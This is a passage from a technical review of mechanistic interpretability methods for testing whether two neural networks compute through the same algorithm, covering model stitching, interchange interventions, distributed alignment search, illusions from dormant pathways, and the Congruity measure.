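Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used for stitching, to rule out leaked shapes. They also replaced the sender's activations with random clusters, made by choosing one random vector per class and adding noise to it. The table gives these results and some from larger networks. In every row, the stitched network has to classify the sender's kind of input. The receiver's own accuracy is measured on its own task, except that the receiver trained on stylised images is scored on ordinary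 ImageNet photographs. Stylised images have altered textures, so a network has to rely more on shape.

| Sender | Receiver trained on | Receiver's own accuracy | Stitched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain colours | Greyscale digits | 99.0% | 100% at every cut |
| Random clusters, no network | ImageNet | 76.1% | 4–5% at the two earliest cuts, 97–100% later |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong | 78.0% | 15% at the earliest cut, 88% at the last |
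| ImageNet network | Stylised ImageNet | 60.2% | 58% at the earliest cut, 74% at the last |
| Stylised-ImageNet network | ImageNet | 76.1% | 11% at the earliest cut, 49% at the last |

Colour was irrelevant to a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and the plain-colour images contained no digits. The stitch succeeded because the sender's activations formed a separate cluster for each class, so the stitch only had to move each cluster to a region that the receiver already assigned to the required label. Smith and colleagues supported this explanation by spreading out the random clusters. Doubling the clusters' radius from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0% with a receiver trained on digits.

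They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This worked well at later layers, so a stitch could turn the representation of a 7 into that of an 8, even though the network must represent the two differently to tell them apart.

In these experiments, except those on the digits with matching colours, the stitch learned a task the receiver had not been trained for. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual procedure, and it makes the results weaker evidence against ordinary comparisons between networks trained on the same task. An untrained sender also reached 100% when they stitched it into a greyscale-digit receiver using plain colours. Running this control would have kept a researcher from crediting the sender's training with the result. But a trained sender may do better than an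 untrained one because it separates the classes by a different cue, and the control doesn't help in that case.

### A reply based on invariances

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts that networks using different cues can appear misleadingly similar. It attributes this to standard stitching, which doesn't account for the networks' invariances. For instance, the digit network is invariant to background colour and a colour network is not, but images in which colour and digit always match can't reveal this difference.

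The same work argues that the usual training objectives are either too loose or too strict. Matching the correct labels or the receiver's outputs is too loose, because the stitch can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions. Direct matching is too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. The work proposes a compromise called functional latent alignment, which trains the stitch so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's activations from the cut up to the second-to-last layer.

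This would detect the stitch from the Clock to the Pizza, because the length of the Pizza's vector after its nonlinear step depends on a − b, and the Clock's angle sum no longer contains a − b.

### Exchange in both directions

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces the one-way stitch with an exchange that has to work in both directions. The method learns one matrix Q for each network, a rotation or reflection with an overall scale. Each Q rearranges its network's activation so that the information affecting behaviour occupies the first few coordinates and everything else occupies the rest. For two networks A and B of equal width, transferring information from A to B gives B the new activation

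h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A],

where D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the identity matrix. B keeps its own remaining coordinates. If A has counted five objects and B three, B should continue as if it had counted five. Training also includes transfers from B to A and between two inputs to the same network, and the final score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

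Grant tested this on small recurrent networks that receive up to 20 objects and must then produce the same number of response symbols. Exchange between two such networks needed about four coordinates, while an ordinary stitch gave nearly perfect results with a map of rank 2, which passes on only two dimensions. Grant gives two reasons why stitching is more permissive. The stitch can use directions in the sender's activation that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. It also replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one workable vector for each behaviour and can leave out the variation that normally accompanies it. The stitch from the Clock to the Pizza does this with one vector for each of the 59 answers.

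Exchanging hidden states worked poorly between the recurrent networks and transformers trained on the same counting task, although their hidden states scored fairly high on CKA and RSA. This agrees with earlier evidence that the recurrent networks carry a running count from step to step, while the transformers recompute it from the earlier symbols each time. Replacing a transformer's state at one step therefore doesn't replace its count. The two kinds of network do use different algorithms, but Grant knew this in advance.

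Grant also used the method to compare language models that Grant had fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Information exchange was more successful between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but it was no more successful between two non-toxic models than between a mixed pair.

Grant acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee that irrelevant activity stays out of the exchange. The method can become equivalent to ordinary stitching if one exchanges all the coordinates. The result also depends on where one cuts the networks. Immediately after attention, the ideal Clock and Pizza fail the test, because no linear map can turn the Pizza's midpoint into a vector that works in the Clock. After the Pizza's nonlinear step, the two networks' vectors differ only in length, and exchanging them gives the right answers in both directions.

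## Can interventions show that two networks compute through different steps?

Stitching moves activations from one network into another. Researchers can also move activations between two runs of the same network to test whether it uses a particular intermediate quantity. To compare two networks this way, a researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, predicts how each swap should change the output of a network that uses that algorithm, and makes the same swaps in both networks.

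### Swapping a stored sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. Each candidate algorithm is a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. One candidate computes a + b and then adds c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. They always give the same answer, but their intermediate quantities differ.

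An alignment links the causal model to the network by assigning each variable to a set of neurons and specifying how to read the variable's value from their activations. The alignment is part of the claim because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source, saves the activation at the location aligned with a variable in the causal model, and then runs the network on the base with the saved activation in place of its own. Making the same replacement in the causal model gives the predicted output. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the location stores a + b, and 1 + 14 = 15 if it stores b + c. The table also includes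 two other quantities the location might hold and a second source, (4, 5, 6), from Geiger and colleagues' illustration.

| Quantity at the location | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| a | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| c | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

Both sources are needed to identify a + b. An output of 12 fits both a + b and b + c with (4, 5, 6), and both a + b and c with (4, 5, 9). Of the four quantities, only a + b gives 12 with both sources.

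If every possible swap has the predicted effect, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how closely a causal model approximates a network. The result always depends on how the two are aligned, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment.

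IIA can differ between networks that give identical answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that answers correctly for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The causal model has two intermediate variables, so there are 2 × 16 = 32 possible swaps. Six have the wrong effect, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. After training on the outcome of one failed swap, the network had an IIA of 100% and still gave the same four answers.

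### From one network to a pair

Evidence that two networks take different steps requires a candidate algorithm that passes intervention tests in one network and fails them in the other, on the same inputs and after an equally thorough search in both. Showing that one candidate passes in the first network and another passes in the second isn't enough, because both candidates might pass in both networks.

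Suppose one network's hidden layer holds (a + b, c) and another's holds (a, b + c). The candidate that computes a + b passes in the first network but fails at that layer in the second under every possible alignment. In the second network, the sources (4, 5, 9) and (4, 9, 5) both produce the hidden state (4, 14), so swapping in values from either one must have the same effect. But with base (1, 2, 3), the candidate predicts 12 for the first source and 16 for the second.

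The same reasoning separates an ideal Clock from an ideal Pizza immediately after attention (another calculation that isn't from the papers). Here the candidate treats the midpoint's two coordinates, (x, y), as separate variables, as the Pizza can, because swapping the whole vector would make both networks give the source's answer. With p = 12 and k = 1, the formula (cos wa, sin wa) puts the number 0 at (1, 0), so the base (0, 0) also has its midpoint at (1, 0). Swapping in only y moves the midpoint to (1, 0.75) with the source (1, 3) and to (1, −0.43) with the source (6, 10). The angles of these points are about 37° and −23°, which double to 74° and −47°. The Pizza therefore answers with the nearest numbers, 2 (at 60°) and 10 (at −60°). Both sources sum to 4 modulo 12, so the Clock has the same vector for both, and no alignment at that layer can reproduce the two results. Real transformers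 are harder to separate this way, because the skip connection also carries a copy of the second number.

Geiger and colleagues tested the same hypotheses on two trained networks, a fine-tuned BERT and a BiLSTM, which is an older, recurrent design. The networks had to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct labels came from an algorithm that works out the relation between each pair of matching phrases, then combines these relations step by step. The researchers asked whether the networks also computed the relations between phrases.

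For each type of phrase and each location, they tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect, counting only sets where at least one swap should change the answer. For almost all types of phrase, they found a substantial set for BERT and a much smaller one for the BiLSTM.

This suggests that BERT followed the algorithm more closely, but the comparison doesn't fully meet the criterion. BERT's test accuracy was 88.5% and the BiLSTM's was 46.3%, so the networks differed in what they computed. The researchers also searched some extra locations in BERT. For each network, they used only examples it had labelled correctly, so the two sets of inputs may have differed.

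### Why a failed search proves little

One working alignment is enough to show that an algorithm passes, but to show that it fails, researchers must rule out every alignment. They can do this in the three-number example because the hidden state merges inputs that the candidate algorithm must keep apart. Large networks seldom merge inputs so neatly, and researchers can test only some of the possible locations. Geiger and colleagues restricted their search to the positions of relevant words because testing every location would have been intractable.

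Redundant copies of a variable can also hide it from an intervention. If a network stores a + b twice and averages the copies, replacing one copy in the example above gives (3 + 9)/2 + 3 = 9 instead of 12, even though the network does compute a + b. Language models have a related redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that backup attention heads can contribute more when researchers disable important heads.

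If the number of alternatives is finite, an exhaustive search can show that none of them works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the smallest set of attention heads whose activations would carry the answer from one input to another. The search covered GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six completed sentences with the right person's name at least 98.9% of the time. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair of heads out of 144 was enough, while in each of the other five models exactly one pair was.

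They also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but they differed in the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in at least 90% of swaps. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The networks' circuits therefore differ, but they may still use the same algorithm, since two units in one network can carry the same variable as three units in another.

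If a candidate only just passes the success threshold in one network and only just fails it in another, the contrast is weak evidence that the networks compute through different steps. In one language model, the number of heads needed for 95% success went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. The number of swaps needed to confirm a result also grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, so a success rate one percentage point above the threshold takes about a hundred times as many swaps to confirm as one ten points above it.

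### Learning which directions to swap

A network may store a variable along a direction that involves many neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which directions to swap. The researcher chooses a candidate algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable may occupy. The method rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates, replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with those from the source input, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs match the candidate's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

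With a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

For example, let s = a + b, and suppose the two hidden neurons hold 0.6s − 0.8c and 0.8s + 0.6c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives the hidden state (−0.6, 4.2), and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (0.6, 10.8). Replacing the base's first neuron value with the source's gives an output of 5.76, and replacing only the second gives 15.24. Along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the base's hidden state has the value 3 and the source's has the value 9, which are their values of a + b. Replacing the 3 with the 9 along v changes the base's hidden state to (3, 9), and the network outputs 12, as predicted.

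A swap along a learned direction can also pass the test for a variable that the network has not computed. Suppose a network receives the three numbers directly and adds a + b first. At its input layer, a swap along (0, 1, 1)/√2 replaces the base's b + c with the source's and leaves a and b − c unchanged. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), the input becomes (1, 6.5, 7.5). The network then computes 1 + 6.5 = 7.5 and adds 7.5 to get 15, as the b + c algorithm predicts, although it never computed b + c. Passing the test is therefore more informative at a layer where the network has already combined some of its inputs.

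### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can have the predicted effect through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, so it is always zero in normal use but would affect the output if it changed.

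We can also swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the disconnected and the dormant neuron. With x = 3 in the base and 7 in the source, the hidden state becomes (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. Swapping the third neuron also gives 7. The disconnected neuron supplies the information about the source, and the swap transfers it to the dormant neuron, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small example, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can give the misleading direction the role of the third neuron.

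Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the ordinary neurons in layer 8 contribute little. Makelov and colleagues swapped this position information between sentences that listed the names in opposite orders, then measured how much of the correct name's lead in logits disappeared. A result of 100% means that the two names have equal logits on average.

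| Swapped activations in the layer 8 neurons | Share of the correct name's lead removed |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| One direction found by distributed alignment search | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Swapping the whole layer slightly helped the correct name, yet swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of that name's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output by itself, as expected if the swap used a dormant pathway. The layer has ample room for such a part, since at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, the running total of earlier layers' outputs, swapping a learned direction removed 140.7% of the lead, and 127.5% after a similar check. Makelov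 and colleagues consider this direction a faithful representation of the position.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments. Whether or not every such case is an illusion, the checks are useful when comparing two networks. If a candidate passes in one network only through a disconnected direction, its failure in the other may mean only that the second network lacks such a dormant pathway, not that it takes different steps.

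### If the map is free, any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can use any invertible map of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

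- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer has a different activation for every input.
- Every layer has some activation that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give the algorithm's variables places in the right order.

Each swapped state combines coordinates from a base and a source. If every input has its own activation, the map back to the network can assign each combination an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The test can then succeed because of computation in the map rather than in the network. The theorem doesn't apply to the small network that stores (a, b + c), because its hidden state is the same for (4, 5, 9) and (4, 9, 5). Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, so we generally can't show that the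 test fails on them by finding inputs that share an activation.

Gradient descent found such maps in the experiments. One task was to decide whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. With rotations, the IIA of an algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network. On the name task, nonlinear maps gave near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm also aligned, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million weights, which can't do the task.

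If a candidate algorithm passes an intervention test even in a random network, then its passing in two trained networks is not evidence of the steps they use. A researcher comparing two networks should therefore run the same search on untrained copies of both.

### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the IIA of linear maps rose during training much as the model's accuracy did, while the most flexible maps scored near the maximum throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

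Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly nonlinear way, but that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. If one network stored a variable linearly and another stored it nonlinearly, a search limited to linear maps would find it only in the first. The two could then appear to use different algorithms when they differed only in how they encoded that variable.

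Tests that use linear maps can also be too easy to pass. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the absurd hypothesis that the language model pythia-1b uses singular verbs for masculine subjects and plural verbs for feminine ones. A competent model should continue both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with "is". Yet swaps along a learned direction made the verb depend strongly on the subject's gender. The map had combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a linear map exists whenever the activations form two groups that are tight and far enough apart for the available steering direction. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

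They found the same problem with a more plausible candidate, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model stores the carry as a variable, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations alone, but they could using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates.

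But deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't use those two dimensions, but not proof, because other parts of the model could have compensated for the deletion. As further evidence, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, where the learned feature was probably genuine, each input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

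These results suggest adding two checks to the comparison. A researcher can delete the directions found in each network to see whether its performance depends on them, and can run the same search for an absurd rule. If the absurd rule passes as easily as the serious candidate, then passing is only weak evidence that the network uses the candidate rule.

### Testing on inputs of a new kind

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. In one experiment on the name task, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the nonlinear map's IIA on the new names was low.

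Testing on held-out examples isn't enough if they are generated in the same way as the training examples, because the high scores on untrained networks came from such examples. A stricter test of two networks would fit the alignment in each using one set of names, or one range of numbers, and compare the networks on another. This still wouldn't remove every misleading match. For example, a map that links gender to whether a verb is singular or plural could carry over to new nouns, because the direction that separates the genders may carry over too.

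### How many explanations fit one network?

Even with exact tests, one network can fit several algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to check the possible explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms:

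- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both passed with an IIA of 100%. Together they had 159 perfect alignments, which differed in the neurons or activation ranges they used. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from circuits, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers on their own. These circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

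XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few cases where the two algorithms could make different predictions. The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments per network rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced both numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search of only the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits.

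Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control it. Multiple explanations are harder to accept when claiming that two networks use different algorithms. If both XOR algorithms fit each network equally well, a researcher who tests one algorithm in the first network and the other in the second can report a difference that the evidence doesn't support.

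Later work examines when circuits are unique. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also trains small networks on logic tasks, and finds that methods that encourage sparse weights are only weakly associated with unique circuits, wider layers lead to many more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks produce more redundancy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons in language models are common when a model's confidence is low and less common when it is high. Comparisons should therefore be more reliable on harder tasks and on inputs where both networks have high confidence.

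The result also depends on whether the networks are compared by whole components or by individual neurons. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks, because they contain mostly the same blocks of neurons. Comparing networks this way could therefore make different procedures look alike. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input, so using them could make one procedure look like several.

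All these tests also require someone to think of the right candidate algorithm first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this by testing whether two networks share an explanation (interpretive equivalence), even if nobody has written that explanation down.

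## Can two networks be compared without explaining either one first?

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva presented *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They hoped to show when an explanation of one network also holds for another, so that researchers would not have to explain every network from scratch.

Their principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The first section described two programs that check a list for duplicates, one by sorting and the other by counting. A network that keeps a table of counts and never orders the list implements only the counting explanation, so the two explanations are not equivalent. Two descriptions of the sorting program that differ only in their variable names fit exactly the same networks, so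 they are equivalent.

The principle refers to whole sets of networks because a single network isn't enough to answer the question. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network fitted two algorithms perfectly, which shows only that the sets of networks implementing those algorithms overlap.

Comparing sets also provides a baseline for judging how large a difference is, which ordinary similarity scores lack. Showing that two networks differ internally is often easy. He et al. built a noisy recurrent network and a feed-forward chain (a network without loops) with identical input–output behaviour. They calculated that recordings of one internal unit should favour the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. But this doesn't show how much two networks can differ while using the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva therefore make variants of each network and test whether the two networks differ more from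 each other than variants of the same network do.

### The Congruity procedure

Their procedure, called Congruity, repeats three steps n times:

1. Make two variants of the first network, A and A′, and two of the second, B and B′, by altering components that don't contribute to the task.
2. Run all four variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Add one point if A is at least as close to A′ as to B, and another if B is at least as close to B′ as to A.

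If s is the total number of points, the score is

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Closeness here means that a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. Let H_A be all of A's hidden activations joined into one long vector, and H_B the same for B. The distance is

d(A, B) = max( min over P of ‖P·H_A − H_B‖, min over Q of ‖H_A − Q·H_B‖ ),

where P and Q are linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Taking the larger error means that two networks are close only if each one's activations predict the other's.

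If the two networks share an explanation and their variants come from the same set in the same proportions, A′ and B are interchangeable, so A is equally likely to be closer to either. Each comparison earns a point half the time, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If the variants instead form two well-separated clusters, every comparison earns a point, so s = 2n and the score is 0. The table shows two other cases.

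| Chance that A is closer to A′ | Chance that B is closer to B′ | s/n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. For example, the activations could be points on a plane, with the first network's variants bunched at the centre of an equilateral triangle and the second network's variants at its corners. The points at the centre are closest to each other, but each corner is 1.73 times as far from another corner as from the centre. If B and B′ are always at different corners, the score is 1, even though the two sets have no point in common. Reporting the two percentages separately would reveal the problem.

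Chance also lowers the score, because any departure from an even split reduces it. With ten repetitions, two networks with identical sets of variants would average about 0.8 rather than 1 (calculated here from the formula).

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on a task where they knew the algorithms. A network receives ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and has to decide whether they are a permutation, with every number appearing exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two, which they call counting-based, look for duplicates without sorting. The table shows three sorting solutions and one counting solution on lists of three numbers.

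| Solution | 3, 1, 2 (a permutation) | 1, 2, 2 (not a permutation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, subtract neighbours, check that the results are equal | 1, 2, 3 → 1, 1: equal | 1, 2, 2 → 1, 0: unequal |
| Sort from high to low, add 0, 1, 2, check that the results are equal | 3, 2, 1 → 3, 3, 3: equal | 2, 2, 1 → 2, 3, 3: unequal |
| Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd: yes | odd, even, even: no |
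| Replace each number with how many are smaller, look for repeats | 2, 0, 1: no repeat | 0, 1, 1: repeat |

They wrote the solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiled each program into a transformer's weights. For each solution, they trained 100 new networks so that interventions on their internal states had the same effects as in the compiled network. The 600 networks had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All were more than 96% accurate.

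Networks with the same solution had high Congruity. The average was 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions and 0.43 among the four sorting solutions. The 0.43 appears to include each sorting solution's comparison with itself. If those four self-comparisons score close to 1, the twelve comparisons between different sorting solutions average about 0.24. An intermediate score makes sense for solutions that all sort the list first and then check it in different ways. Sun and Toneva suggest using Congruity as a graded measure of broad differences, but they give no threshold above which two solutions count as variants of one algorithm.

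This experiment shows that Congruity can separate sets of implementations once a researcher has them, but it leaves out the hardest part of the method, which is producing the right sets. Sun and Toneva produced the variants by training networks to follow a known algorithm. Someone comparing two networks with unknown algorithms would have to alter spare components instead, which the experiment did not test.

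### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva did alter spare components in their next test, which used pretrained language models and the name task from the previous section. Earlier circuit analyses had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by changing attention heads outside the published circuit. While the model processed a sentence such as "When John went to the store with Mary, John gave milk to", they replaced those heads' outputs with the outputs from the same sentence with the names swapped. They then compared activations over 200 sentences.

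The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that the heads that copy a name to the output may have similar activations in these models.

The high scores within the Pythia family are encouraging. Its largest model has about 17 times as many weights as its smallest, so the measure isn't just detecting size. The low scores between families are harder to interpret because the families also differ in architecture and training data, and either difference could separate their activations even if the algorithm were the same. The test also wasn't fully independent, since the published analyses supplied both the expected answer and the list of heads to leave alone.

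An experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests a stricter test. The paper trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Under one cue, the network copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from memorised pairs. Disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six trained networks. Congruity should therefore be low between the two cues and high between two sets of prompts with the same cue. Because both rules are in the same network, differences in architecture or training couldn't explain the result.

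Sun and Toneva made this kind of comparison within GPT-2, where the right answer wasn't known. They compared the circuit that GPT-2 uses to label parts of speech with the activations it uses to predict the next token. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar. It was no higher than average for articles and prepositions. The overall score of 0.48 is higher than the average among the four sorting solutions, so a score from one experiment can't serve as a standard for another.

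All of this evidence comes from Sun and Toneva's own experiments. Nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of Congruity as of October 2026.

### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also proved theorems that connect explanations, circuits and activations. They define the distance between two explanations, D, as the farthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other (the Hausdorff distance between the two sets). The diameter of a set, κ, is the largest distance between two of its members. If R₁ and R₂ are the two networks' activations, the first theorem is

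D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d(R₁, R₂) + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

The last four terms allow for errors:

- Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ.
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error of a linear translation between each network's output and any of its layers, in either direction.
- ω limits the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations.

Two explanations must therefore be close if the activations are similar, the errors are small, and each explanation has only a narrow range of implementations. If the ranges are wide, κ₁ and κ₂ are large and the theorem guarantees little.

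The second theorem goes in the other direction:

D ≥ [d(R₁, R₂) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)] / (λ + 1).

λ limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. The theorems also assume that the distance between circuits depends only on parts one can recover from the activations. The first theorem requires at least one implementation of the second explanation that fits the first network's architecture and has activations that translate well to and from the output.

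A lemma in the same paper implies that the second theorem can never serve its purpose, which is to show that explanations differ when activations differ enough. One can translate the first network's activations into its output with an error of at most δ₁, replace that output with the second network's, adding an error of at most Δ, and translate the result into the second network's activations with an error of at most δ₂. The distance d(R₁, R₂) is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the right-hand side of the theorem is never positive. Sun and Toneva don't mention this consequence.

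Requiring the translation to be linear is also demanding. In an ideal Pizza, for example, no linear map from the midpoint recovers any of the variation in the logits, so δ has to be about as large as that variation.

A third theorem concerns Congruity directly. It gives a lower limit on p, the chance that a comparison earns a point:

p ≥ 1 − P[d(A, A′) > κ₁ + ε] − P[d(A, B) < D − ε].

The idea is that if two explanations differ, a network should usually be closer to its own variant, unless its variants are widely scattered or the other network happens to be nearby. But the theorem allows any positive ε, which can't be right. For a large enough ε, the probabilities of both exceptions vanish and p would have to be 1, even for two identical sets, where symmetry makes it 1/2. The proof works if κ₁ + ε is smaller than D − ε. This requires the distance between the two sets to exceed the first set's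 diameter, and a researcher would not know in advance whether it does.

### Variants the procedure doesn't reach

The principle concerns every implementation of an explanation, but the procedure samples only a few. Sun and Toneva assume that some intervention on the original network can reach each of the others, and they calculate how many random interventions one needs to estimate a set's diameter. To get within a chosen error, except with probability q, it is enough to make

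m ≥ [ln C + ln(1/q)] / p_min

interventions. C is the number of small regions needed to cover the set, and p_min is the chance of landing in the least likely region. If the interventions never reach some region, p_min is 0 and no number of samples is enough. In the GPT-2 and Pythia test, all ten variants of a model had the same trained weights and the same circuit, and only the heads outside the circuit changed.

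Modular addition shows why this matters. Take two ideal Clocks, one with the circle k = 3 and the other with k = 5. Altering spare components never changes the circle, so each network remains closer to its own variants than to the other network. Congruity is 0, although both networks follow the Clock's steps. It is also 0 between an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza with the same circle. The underlying distance even places the Clock and the Pizza closer together than the two Clocks. A linear map can build the Pizza's midpoint from embeddings that the Clock also has, but it can't turn waves of one frequency into waves of another. (These results are calculated here from the definitions.)

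If a researcher included interventions that change the circle, the two Clocks would score close to 1. But the researcher would have to decide beforehand that the choice of circle isn't part of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the chosen interventions determine the level at which Congruity compares two networks.

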